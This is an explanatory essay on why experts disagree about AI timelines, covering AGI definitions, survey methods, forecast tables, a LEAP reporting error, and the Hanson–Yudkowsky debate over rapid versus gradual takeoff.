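# Why experts disagree about AI timelines, and whether outlying forecasts rest on evidence or on argument

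## What exactly are the forecasters disagreeing about?

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability. That level is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches skilled humans across nearly all cognitive work. Superintelligence is the level beyond AGI, at which AI is far better than the best humans in nearly every cognitive field. Researchers, economists and practised forecasters give dates for AGI that range from "already here" to the next century, and a few say never. They disagree as much about what happens after AGI. Some expect the first human-level system to far surpass the rest of the world within weeks, while others expect a long stretch of fast growth in which most of the economy takes part. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued over this on a shared blog in 2008, and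 much of the later discussion still uses their framing.

People who compare AI forecasts often treat three questions as one: when AI will reach human level, how fast it will then improve beyond that level, and whether that progress will happen in one project or across the whole economy.

### The date and the takeoff

Takeoff usually means the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers, describes it loosely as AI going from a small source of influence in the world to an overwhelming one. In a local takeoff, one project pulls far ahead of everyone else, while in a global takeoff the whole economy speeds up.

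Suppose two forecasters, Marta and Joel, both think AGI will probably arrive around 2045. Marta expects the laboratory that builds it to have a superintelligence by the following spring, with no close competitor. Joel expects the progress from AGI to superintelligence to take twenty years and involve thousands of firms. Their forecasts would look the same on a chart of AGI dates.

Now change the numbers. Marta says 2032 and Joel says 2075, but both think that about three years will separate AGI from superintelligence and that no project will ever lead by more than a few months. The same chart would put them 43 years apart, though they have no quarrel at all about takeoff. (Speed and locality can come apart too: an economy that doubled every few months with no single firm in front would be going through a takeoff both very fast and global.)

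Real survey answers show the same separation. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked 2,778 researchers about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, the expected date moved 13 years closer, but the answers about takeoff stayed the same. In both years the median respondent gave a 20% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of HLMI, and an 80% chance within thirty. Medians of round-number guesses can hide small shifts, but these show no change comparable to the one in the expected date.

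The questions affect one another. If takeoff is gradual, AI systems well short of human level are already useful. They bring in money and speed up research, which brings AGI closer. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* lays out the case for a position its writers associate with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. One of its claims is that a slow takeoff is more likely if AGI comes soon than if it comes late.

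"Slow takeoff" refers to the pace of the change rather than how far away it is, though the term is easy to misread. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's scheme, as AI Impacts describes it, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. The AI researcher Paul Christiano calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, which is fast by economists' standards. One post criticizes the term in its title, *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*.

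These usages classify Tom Davidson's model of takeoff differently. As *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* summarises it, AI would go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, measured by economic value, to 100% in about three years, with significantly superhuman systems within another year. This is moderate on Bostrom's scale. Others had been calling that kind of path slow, but Davidson rejects the name because progress can be continuous and still alarmingly fast.

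Labels for people also mislead. Christiano succeeded Hanson as the leading defender of gradual takeoff, but *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that he still put the chance of a fast takeoff at about a third.

### The bar behind the date

A forecast date for AGI depends heavily on what the forecaster counts as AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing group of scientists, industry figures, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters, who are generalists with a proven record of accuracy in short-range forecasting tournaments. For this panel, AGI means a commercial system that beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in the job, at no more than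 five times the cost of human labour. That is a demanding standard, though a footnote to the same post words it differently, as beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

Other definitions are harder or easier to meet. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) uses the initials HLMI, as Grace and colleagues do, but its definition is easier. It requires machines that collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. Some definitions are hard to rank. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* criticises the one used on the forecasting site Metaculus as both too strict and too lax. The definition requires robotics, which lags behind, but not the ability to work independently over long periods or produce new scientific ideas, so a system could meet it and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

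Wording matters even where the content barely changes. Grace and colleagues also asked some respondents about "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. The answers were about 70 years later than those for HLMI, although an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks and one would expect roughly the same date. The researchers do not know why, but they note other differences between the questions: only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption, and only the occupations question followed a series of questions about particular jobs. The Hungarian news site Portfolio, in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), puts the gap at 56 years in the latest round, which AI Impacts published in September 2026 from answers collected in December 2024. AI Impacts'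 *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* found that the HLMI figures get far more coverage, so most readers see only the earlier date.

The form of the answer also affects the forecast. In 2023, respondents who were asked for the year by which HLMI had a 50% chance of arriving gave a date 17 years away. Others gave probabilities for fixed years, and their answers implied 34 years. Grace and colleagues could not tell which form was more accurate and weighted them equally.

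### How to read a forecast

A good timeline is a probability distribution that gives some chance to every year. Its median is the year by which the forecaster thinks AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. The median is not necessarily the most likely year, and it doesn't show how sure the forecaster is. The spread shows that, for example through the years by which the probability reaches 25% and 75%. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, the forecast was a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, so writers could use the same forecast to support either an alarmed article or a calm one.

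A group's average forecast can be spread over many years because everyone in the group is unsure, or because its members are confident but contradict each other. Grace and colleagues' headline year comes from such an average. They fitted a smooth curve to each respondent's three answers, averaged the curves, and took the year in which the average crosses 50%. For LEAP, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, attribute about half of the variation across all the panel's questions to uncertainty within each expert's own forecasts and half to disagreement between experts.

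Many published dates are also conditional. Suppose a forecaster says "50% by 2050, if it happens this century", and gives an 80% chance that it happens this century. The plain probability of AGI by 2050 is then

0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, or 40%.

So 2050 is the median only if we assume AGI comes before 2100. The unconditional probability reaches 50% some years later, when the conditional probability reaches 62.5% (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5). A forecaster who gave AGI less than an even chance of arriving this century would have no unconditional median before 2100, whatever their conditional median.

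These happen to be the LEAP experts' figures from spring 2026: a median of 80% for AGI before 2100 and, if so, a median year of 2050. But one cannot simply multiply them and announce that the experts give 40%, because the two numbers are separate medians and may come from different people. Three invented forecasters show what can go wrong:

| | Happens this century | By 2050, if it happens this century | By 2050, plainly |
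|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 90% | 20% | 18% |
| Forecaster B | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Forecaster C | 30% | 90% | 27% |
| Group median | 80% | 50% | 27% |

For the LEAP question, panelists had to forecast whether more than half of the panel would *agree* that AGI exists, which is a forecast about opinion as well as about machines. This distinction is easy to lose in a write-up, and the institute revised an earlier report and the post *Introducing LEAP* after an error over this kind of question came to light.

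Forecasts can also depend on assumptions about the state of the world. Grace and colleagues told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the group behind the AI Futures model, assumes that developers go as fast as is technically feasible. Anyone who expects regulation, war or a voluntary pause to slow development would need to move its dates later.

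### Outliers

An outlier forecast lies far from the middle of a named group of informed forecasters, on either the early or the late side, so whether a forecast is an outlier depends on the group. A forecast of 2050 matches the conditional median of LEAP's experts. *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), an article on the Romanian technology site Playtech, reports an October 2026 poll of 103 AI researchers by the publication Cybernews. In that poll, 22.3% said that AGI already exists and another 43.7% expected it within five years, so a forecast of 2050 would be in the late minority. Part of the contrast is surely due to the definition, since Cybernews asked only for a broad range of intellectual tasks at the level of a well-trained human, and 103 people is a small sample.

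Lab leaders who warn of imminent superintelligence are also far from the middle of the LEAP forecasts. Murphy and colleagues note that the overwhelming majority of those forecasts fall well short of such warnings. But these leaders' views may be quite ordinary among lab leaders.

People often mistake the uncertainty within a typical forecast for the disagreement between forecasters. Assuming again that AGI arrives this century, LEAP's experts gave a 25% chance that it arrives by 2039 and a 75% chance that it arrives by 2065. Those years describe a typical expert's uncertainty. They do not show how many experts have a median of 2035, so we cannot use them to tell whether 2035 is an outlier. Forecasters' own impressions are not much help either. Grace and colleagues asked 671 respondents how much their views on the timing of HLMI differed from the typical AI researcher's, and only 10% said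 "a lot", even though individual dates in the survey varied enormously.

### Evidence and argument

A forecast far from the middle can still be right. Its credibility depends on the evidence or argument supporting it, and critics tend to confuse the two.

Evidence for a view is an observation that was more probable under that view than under its rival. Its strength is measured by the likelihood ratio, which is the observation's probability under one view divided by its probability under the other. Suppose a reader gives a 20% chance to an "early" view of AGI and 80% to a "late" one, or odds of 1 to 4. Then an AI system finishes a month-long research project unaided, which had a 60% chance of happening by now under the early view and a 20% chance under the late one.

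The likelihood ratio is 0.6 ÷ 0.2 = 3. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 : 4 by 3 gives 3 : 4, so the probability of the early view rises from 20% to 3/7, or about 43%.

If both views had made the result 90% likely, the ratio would be 1, and the result should not change the reader's confidence in either view, however impressive the system. This is one reason two people can look at the same chart of AI progress without changing their forecasts.

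Forecasters sometimes accept the same measurement but disagree about what would follow from it. METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025) reports significant disagreement over what measurements of AI's research ability imply. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, worked with the Forecasting Research Institute to ask eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters what they would expect to happen under several hypothetical conditions. The pilot is far too small to represent expert opinion, but the design is sensible because it lets people disagree about the implications before anyone has a result to defend.

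An argument draws out what known facts imply, without adding new observations. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* defends this way of predicting with the example of a single 100-megaton explosion over New York. We can work out whether it would cause human extinction from the energy released and the economic effects of losing the region, without setting off a bomb or collecting similar cases. The example is persuasive because people have tested the physics many times, so the argument rests on past observations even though the case is new. It is much less clear whether claims about self-improving AI have premises anywhere near as solid, and an argument with a shaky premise can deserve little weight even if its logic is sound.

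A sound argument can rightly change a forecast without new data because people haven't worked out everything their beliefs imply. Bayes's rule, used in the calculation above, gives the right response to an observation only if the forecaster's probabilities are already consistent, and often they aren't. For example, someone might expect machines to do every task by 2047 but every occupation only by 2116, without ever having compared the two answers. A colleague then points out that occupations consist of tasks. Unless the forecaster can name something in an occupation that isn't a task, at least one of the dates has to change, though the colleague's point doesn't show which.

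## How far apart are the forecasts, and who holds the outlying ones?

By October 2026, the median forecasts of informed groups for the arrival of AGI ranged from about 2030 to 2050. Individual views ranged more widely, from laboratory heads who expected AGI within a year or two to sceptics who doubted that present methods would ever produce it.

The LEAP experts are at the late end of the groups, with a median forecast of 2050, assuming AGI arrives this century. On the same assumption, the panel's superforecasters said 2047, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. AI researchers in the latest AI Impacts survey gave 2042 for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, Portfolio reports. They answered in December 2024, so they could not take into account anything that happened in 2025 or 2026.

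Other methods give earlier dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, puts the central estimates from prediction markets and from models based on trends in computing power in the 2030s. In July 2026, the forecast on Metaculus, where members of the public enter predictions, was October 2032 for the first general AI system. People who work on AI risk tend to give similar dates. In February 2026, 59 people due to attend a summit on existential risk gave a median of 2033. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, gives 2034 for AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, with a 25% chance by 2027 and 75% by 2045.

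The heads of the laboratories have mostly named earlier years. In January 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI would be better than nearly everyone at nearly everything by 2026 or 2027. That same month Sam Altman of OpenAI said AGI would probably come during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. In December 2024 Elon Musk of xAI wrote that AI was almost certain to exceed the intelligence of all humans combined by 2030. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was more cautious, saying in August 2025 that it would take five to ten years, possibly nearer five. These remarks come from interviews, essays and social media, so it is often unclear whether the speaker meant an even chance or something closer to a confident prediction.

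Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project forecast a narrower milestone, the "automated coder". This is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In early 2026 both moved their dates earlier, partly because of METR's time horizon, the length of task (in skilled-human working time) that an AI completes at a stated success rate. They had thought this length was doubling every 5.5 months, but Kokotajlo changed his estimate to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5. If the rate held steady, a milestone ten doublings away would arrive in 40 or 45 months instead of 55.

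Two of the best-known sceptics have raised objections that don't include a date. The AI researcher Yann LeCun calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, as Alliancy reported in *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (September 2026). The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputed claims that AGI had already arrived, according to Expansión's *AGI has arrived* (September 2026). Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, did give a date, telling the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. The most distant forecast, Robin Hanson's, is also the oldest. In 2012 he extrapolated from the previous twenty years of progress and concluded that human-level AI was probably at least a century away at that pace.

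| Who | When they answered | What AI has to do | Middle or stated date | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | January 2025 | Beat nearly everyone at nearly everything | 2026 or 2027 | |
| Altman | January 2025 | "AGI" | "Probably" by January 2029 | |
| Cybernews poll (Playtech) | October 2026 | Match a well-trained person on a wide range of intellectual tasks | Three to five years away | 22% say it exists; 4% say it is impossible |
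| Metaculus | July 2026 | Meet a broad test that includes robotics | October 2032 | |
| Summit attendees | February 2026 | "AGI" | 2033 | |
| Alexander (Astral Codex Ten) | Undated | Be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 2034 | 25% by 2027, 75% by 2045 |
| Hassabis | August 2025 | Show every human cognitive ability | 2030 to 2035 | |
| Karpathy | October 2025 | "AGI" | About 2035 | |
| AI Impacts, tasks (Portfolio) | December 2024 | Do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 | |
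| LEAP superforecasters (Forecasting Research Institute) | April–May 2026 | Beat top professionals in all non-physical jobs | 2047, if before 2100 | |
| LEAP experts (Forecasting Research Institute) | April–May 2026 | The same | 2050, if before 2100 | 25% by 2039, 75% by 2065 |
| AI Impacts, occupations (Portfolio) | December 2024 | Do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2098 | |

### How much of the gap is definition?

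The same people can give forecasts decades apart when the definition of AI changes. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) surveyed attendees of three AI conferences in 2018. The median respondent saw an even chance that within 25 years AI could do 90% of the tasks people are paid for, and that within 50 years it could do 99%. Someone reporting the survey could have given either 2043 or 2068 with equal justification.

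Metaculus has a similar pair of questions. In July 2026 its forecasters predicted "weakly general AI" by August 2028, about four years before their date for the first general system. The two groups of forecasters overlap but are not identical, so this comparison is slightly less reliable.

The AI Impacts surveys show the largest effect, with 56 years between the tasks and occupations forecasts in the latest round. Respondents to the two questions disagreed much less about how soon full automation was conceivable than about when it was likely. In the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues report, respondents gave the tasks milestone a 10% chance by 2027 and the occupations milestone a 10% chance by 2037. Those dates are ten years apart, whereas the 50% dates were 69 years apart.

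One explanation is that "full automation of labor" made respondents think about economic deployment as well as capability. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reads the question as requiring both, although it asked when occupations would become fully *automatable*, which is about what machines could do. Even if respondents had deployment in mind, 56 years is a very long delay for machines that already do every task better and more cheaply. Alexander, writing on Astral Codex Ten, estimates a comparable lag, giving an even chance that it will take under ten years to go from AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs to AI that actually does half of them. This is one blogger's informed guess, and the last few occupations might take far longer than the first half, but deployment alone seems unlikely to account for the whole gap.

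In his reanalysis for AI Impacts, Tom Adamczewski recommends combining the two questions into one forecast. He is moderately confident in this change, and much more confident that write-ups should show the range of individual answers.

Pooling the answers to the two questions seems reasonable if the difference in wording is incidental, but if respondents understood the questions differently, the pooled date is not a forecast for either one.

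Definitions can therefore move a date by a few years to many decades, and the groups in the table are mostly less than twenty years apart. Different definitions could explain gaps of that size, but they don't seem to explain the one between the two expert surveys. AI Impacts asked about every task, including physical work, while LEAP asked only about non-physical work and allowed AI to fall short on a tenth of the tasks in each job. The AI Impacts standard seems harder to meet, yet its date is eight years earlier. The LEAP date also assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which pulls it forward, so the gap would be wider without that assumption. Some of the gap may come from the way each survey combines its answers, and some from LEAP's requirement that most of the panel agree that AGI exists. The rest looks like real disagreement between two groups of experts.

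### The LEAP wording error

In the first wave of LEAP, in summer 2025, panelists read three descriptions of AI at the end of 2030, labelled slow, moderate and rapid progress. They then forecast what percentage of the panel would choose each one as the best match for reality. The average expert's answer was 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow progress. The institute's report and announcement misdescribed these figures as the chances of rapid and slow progress, and many readers misunderstood them as a result.

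Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, objected that a share of votes is not a probability. A pollster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be almost certain that the candidate will win. The same thing can happen here. Suppose a panelist is 80% sure that progress will be slow, and expects 70% of the panel to choose "slow" if it is and 10% to choose it if it isn't. The average share she should expect is

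0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.58, or 58%.

Her answer would be 58%, though her probability is 80%. The two numbers are certain to match only if the panel will be unanimous whatever happens (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8). One of the report's authors defended the method by arguing that asking people to predict each other's judgements lets researchers reward accuracy on questions with no objective answer. That is a good reason to ask the question, but the answer is still a prediction of other people's judgements rather than a probability.

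The choice of scenarios caused a second dispute. Even the "slow" scenario included AI that could handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots that could load a dishwasher in some homes. Panelists who expected less progress had no lower option. The same author replied that "best match" covers any outcome slower than the slow scenario. That is correct, but a reader who saw only the label "slow" would not know how much progress the scenario assumed.

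By early December 2025 the institute had corrected the report and the announcement. In the corrected text, the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The error does not affect the 2050 date, because in the later question experts directly estimated the probability that most of the panel would agree and the year when that would happen.

### How the dates have moved

AI Impacts has asked nearly the same questions since 2016, which makes its series the longest of its kind. In the first round, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* 

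In a survey published in 2017, 352 researchers put the 50% date for automating every occupation 122 years away, at about 2138. The later figures come from Grace and colleagues and, for 2024, from Portfolio.

| Answers from | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

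(Portfolio has 2059 instead of 2060 for the 2022 tasks date, a difference too small to matter here.)

Between 2016 and 2022 the tasks date hardly moved, and the occupations date moved 26 years further into the future. Nearly all the change towards earlier dates came afterwards. From August 2022 to December 2024, the expected wait for the tasks milestone fell from 38 years to 18.

Some of that fall may reflect a change in who was answering. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says the survey expanded in 2023 from authors at two publication venues to authors at six, and the largest drop came in that round. The questions were nearly identical, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), but a different mix of respondents could shift the median by years without anyone having changed their mind. In 2016, Asian respondents expected the tasks milestone in 30 years and North Americans in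 74, as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports. That 44-year difference is more than twice the change in the headline date over the following eight years. The further five-year drop in 2024 is easier to trust, since the survey drew on six venues in both rounds.

How much expert opinion appears to have changed also depends on the starting survey. Müller and Bostrom (2025), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, describe a survey from 2012 and 2013 whose median date for high-level machine intelligence was between 2040 and 2050. It does not belong in the same series because its respondents and definition were different. But measured from that survey, expert opinion appears to have returned to roughly where it was, rather than moved nineteen years closer, as it does when measured from 2016.

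Metaculus's forecast has recently moved later. In December 2024, according to 80,000 Hours, its median for the first general AI system was 2031, and by July 2026 it was October 2032. AI Futures moved its forecast earlier during that period. The Metaculus change is small compared with the width of any of these forecasts, but it means that not all timelines are getting shorter.

### Outliers, and in which company

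A forecaster whose median is 2028 would be far from both the LEAP experts and the researchers surveyed in 2023, but close to Altman's stated view and later than Amodei's. The typical LEAP expert gives only a 25% chance of AGI by 2039, even assuming that it arrives this century, so the chance by 2028 must be much lower. The typical researcher in the 2023 survey gave about a 10% chance of the tasks milestone by 2027.

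The median LEAP expert gives a 20% chance that AGI will not arrive before 2100. On this panel, someone who expects no AGI this century is therefore probably less of an outlier than someone who forecasts it for 2028, though the first view would sound far more eccentric at an AI company.

Karpathy's "decade away" implies a date of about 2035, which is within Hassabis's range and fifteen years earlier than the LEAP experts' median. It is also earlier than 2039, the year by which those experts see a one-in-four chance. Many people read his forecast as a sceptic's because they were comparing it with the laboratory heads' forecasts.

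LeCun's view that AGI needs something new is not unusual either. In the Cybernews poll that Playtech describes, 52.4% of the researchers said AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough, and only 19.4% said current methods were enough. Yet 66% thought that AGI already existed or would arrive within five years. At least 18% of the sample must have given both answers. A fair number of respondents apparently expect the breakthrough soon, so agreeing with LeCun about large language models doesn't rule out an early timeline.

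It is less clear how far laboratory staff as a whole differ from other experts. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 and found that academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the frontier laboratories. LEAP's first three waves, by contrast, found few differences between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists. Only 32 of 408 comparisons between these groups were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about 20. Both findings could be right. Just 20 of the 76 industry panelists worked at one of five leading AI companies, so a distinctive view among laboratory staff could easily be hidden in the industry average. The interviews were also about runaway progress, while most of the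 LEAP questions were about more ordinary developments.

The AI Impacts surveys cannot settle this, because they probably include too few people from the frontier companies. Portfolio explains that AI Impacts finds its respondents through published papers, and those companies have been publishing less. About 10% of the people invited to the latest round replied, leaving 1,580 respondents after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake. If staff at the frontier companies do expect earlier dates, a sample with more of them would have a median before 2042.

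Groups can also form around a shared forecast. In the 2018 survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, people at a conference on human-level AI gave earlier dates, with less uncertainty, than people at two general AI conferences, as one would expect if people who think human-level AI is near are keener to attend. A forum commenter raised a similar objection to the February 2026 summit, saying that the organisers had chosen guests partly for their agreement with a particular set of ideas and then given them reading that promoted those ideas. A median of 2033 from such a group reflects what its members believe, but their agreement adds little support for the date.

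The public's forecasts are often outliers compared with those of experts. LEAP asked when AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028 and the median expert 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, while the public's answer was 2037. Superforecasters gave earlier dates than experts for both this question and AGI, despite a reputation for caution about dramatic change.

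## What did Hanson and Yudkowsky claim about rapid and gradual takeoff?

Hanson and Yudkowsky held most of their debate in late 2008, in posts on the blog Overcoming Bias. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts and a transcript of their 2011 in-person debate. They were arguing about what they called "foom", a takeoff in which one AI project improves itself so fast that it overtakes the rest of the world.

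On 18 November 2008, in a post titled "Setting the Stage", Hanson listed what he thought he and Yudkowsky agreed on. Machine intelligence would more likely than not appear within a century, although progress so far didn't strongly suggest it would appear in the next few decades. Its impact would be almost unprecedented. Some people should already be working on making it "friendly". Long historical trends were a weak guide to the future.

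Hanson and Yudkowsky used "machine intelligence" to cover both hand-coded AI and whole brain emulation, in which engineers would scan a brain in fine detail and run a computer model of its cells. Hanson expected emulation to work first, in roughly two to six decades, while Yudkowsky thought hand-coded AI would probably come first. This helps explain why Hanson accepted "within a century" for machine intelligence in 2008 but, in a 2012 estimate that excluded emulation, put human-level AI at least a century away.

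Hanson thought their largest disagreement was over the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful suddenly and without warning. He put it at less than 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it at more than 10%. In the reply printed with the post, Yudkowsky did not address that estimate. He said only that he hadn't invented the idea, which he credited to the statistician I. J. Good.

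Even at its smallest, the gap is wide. Going from 1% to 10%, or from odds of 1:99 to 1:9, would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of 11. But Hanson was rating a scenario in which the AI is hand-coded, there is only one of it, and the change is sudden. Someone can think that combination very unlikely and still expect, as Hanson did, that machine intelligence will transform the world within a few years.

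### A company that improves its own tools

Hanson opened the debate with an imaginary company called UberTool, which has found a set of tools that are unusually good for improving one another. Its engineers use them to make better tools, then repeat the process with those. The company keeps the results to itself until its costs are low enough to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. People have always used tools to improve tools, but by his count no more than three bursts of mutual improvement in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

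The closest real case Hanson knew was that of Douglas Engelbart, a computer pioneer who in 1962 proposed using computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools. Engelbart then led a skilled team that worked on the idea for years, and in 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team had a head start on a powerful general technology, but that was not enough to take over the world. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson doubted that even seeing modern software would have helped the team much, because most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

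Yudkowsky thought the comparison missed the point. He argued that a computer might make someone 10% better at various tasks, some of them involving computers, but a mouse can't design better mice. He wrote that things might have gone differently if every click had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point. Hanson thought 10% was far too low for an office worker with modern tools. Yudkowsky answered that office work was irrelevant, since only improvements that help make the next one can compound. His reply is fair, but it leaves very few past cases that could count for or against foom, because nobody has yet had a tool of that kind.

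Hanson and Yudkowsky had by then been arguing for a decade about the size of the insights behind AI progress. In an exchange quoted in *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman* (Yudkowsky, 1998), Hanson argued that if half a dozen big insights accounted for most progress in AI, they would fit on one short page, and anyone who understood that page would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else. He thought this was plainly false, so he concluded that the many little insights that take years to absorb must matter a great deal. Yudkowsky countered with new work in biology that challenged the idea that evolution is an accumulation of tiny mutations.

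Hanson accepted that one competitor sometimes wins everything. The first form of life on Earth seems to have wiped out every trace of any others. He listed conditions that make this more likely, such as a design that depends on a few crucial choices, or early wins that make later wins easier. Leaks of information make it less likely, because rivals can copy the leader. He thought farmers and industrialists had much smaller leads than early life mainly because information leaked more easily by then. Yudkowsky agreed with every factor on the list and added several of his own, including "recursivity", meaning how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own improvement. Hanson wasn't sure he understood that one.

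### Growth that nearly everyone shares

Hanson had published a forecast a few months before the debate in *Economics Of The Singularity*, an article for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. It divides economic history into eras, each with a fairly steady doubling time, separated by rare, abrupt switches. His later blog post, *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, gives much the same figures and adds one for the growth of animal brains before humans.

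| Era | What doubled | Doubling time | Speed-up over the era before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | Brain size | About 30 million years | |
| Hunting and gathering | Human population | About 250,000 years | About 120-fold |
| Farming | Population and output | About 900 years | About 250-fold |
| Industry | World output | About 15 years | About 60-fold |
| Next, if the pattern holds | World output | A week to a month | 60- to 250-fold |

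The last row doesn't quite follow from the others. Fifteen years divided by 60 is about three months, and divided by 250 is about three weeks, so the article's figures imply slower doubling than "a week to a month". This matters little to the argument, since an economy that doubled every three months would still grow sixteenfold in a year.

Each switch also took less time than one doubling in the era before it. Hanson calculated that if the next switch were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution by this measure, the economy would begin to double every year within three years of the first clear break from trend. Two years after that, it might have grown a millionfold.

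This extrapolates a long way from two reasonably well-documented switches and a third that is much more speculative. Hanson acknowledged the uncertainty when Yudkowsky asked how surprised he would be if the series stopped, and gave a probability of between a quarter and a half that it would not continue roughly as before.

He had another reason, besides the pattern, to expect a switch. Most income in rich countries pays for human labour, and workers take years to grow up and go to school. A factory could make machine workers as fast as customers wanted them. Their cost would fall as computing got cheaper, and heavier use of computers would make computers improve faster. According to IEEE Spectrum, machines that merely match people at most mental tasks would be enough for this, regardless of how fast they get smarter.

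Hanson expected a change that would take a few years at most and leave the economy growing faster than any in history. That is a moderate takeoff on Bostrom's scale, so "gradual" is a poor description of his position, though people often use it. He thought ownership of the change would be spread out. The article argues that improving one part of a complex system usually improves the whole only a little, so systems with more parts improve more smoothly, and the world economy has more parts than anything else people have made.

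### A race to copy the brain

Hanson's post "Emulations Go Foom" gave a more detailed picture. He supposed that dozens of groups would try to emulate a brain once a 1% chance of success cost less than a billion dollars, and that most would fail within a decade. When one succeeded, investors would pour money into its rivals. Hanson found it hard to see how the leader could be much more than a year ahead, because he couldn't imagine many different ways to emulate a brain. Some project would start selling emulations as soon as they cost well below the wages of some skilled profession, since the revenue would be irresistible even if selling meant more leaks. Nobody would take over the world, though the project's owners might make trillions and a leading country might dominate others as Britain once did.

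Carl Shulman, a researcher who wrote guest posts during the debate, thought a lead of that size could be decisive. A project could scan a few people who shared its aims, make millions of copies of them and run the copies a thousand times faster than a human brain. A six-month lead would then give each copy 500 years of working time. Hanson replied that the copies would fall out, as twins and ideologues do, and that human projects leak information to each other far more than humans leaked it to chimpanzees. He admitted that an economically powerful Stalin might run an emulation project the way Shulman described, and suggested that everyone agree to avoid it.

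Shulman still asked why Hanson would give such a project a probability below 1% if it could succeed. Hanson's 1% was for hand-coded AI and didn't cover emulations. But the objection does point to a weakness in the scenario, which depends on the leader choosing to sell. The faster the growth, the more a leader could gain by keeping its machines to itself. If projects doubled in size every month, one that was a year ahead would be about 4,000 times larger than its rivals.

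### Intelligence as a search

Yudkowsky focused instead on the growth of intelligence, which he described as a kind of search, the ability to hit a small target in a huge space of possibilities. Nearly every way of rearranging a car's atoms produces something that can't travel, so a process that reliably produces cars must be very good at searching. He called this kind of search optimisation. Natural selection also optimises, because the random variations that copy themselves best become more common, but it takes millions of years to produce a complex new design, whereas a human programmer can design a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon.

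Yudkowsky argued that in both evolution and human science, the process or brain doing the searching hardly changes. Species evolve, but the cycle of mutation and selection stays the same apart from a few rare improvements such as sex. Scientists build on one another's discoveries, but their brains have the same design as those of the first farmers. An AI that could rewrite its own code would differ because each improvement could make it better at finding the next. He gave the example of a labourer pushing a wheelbarrow, whose distance grows linearly with time if he walks at a constant speed, but exponentially if his speed is proportional to the distance he has already covered.

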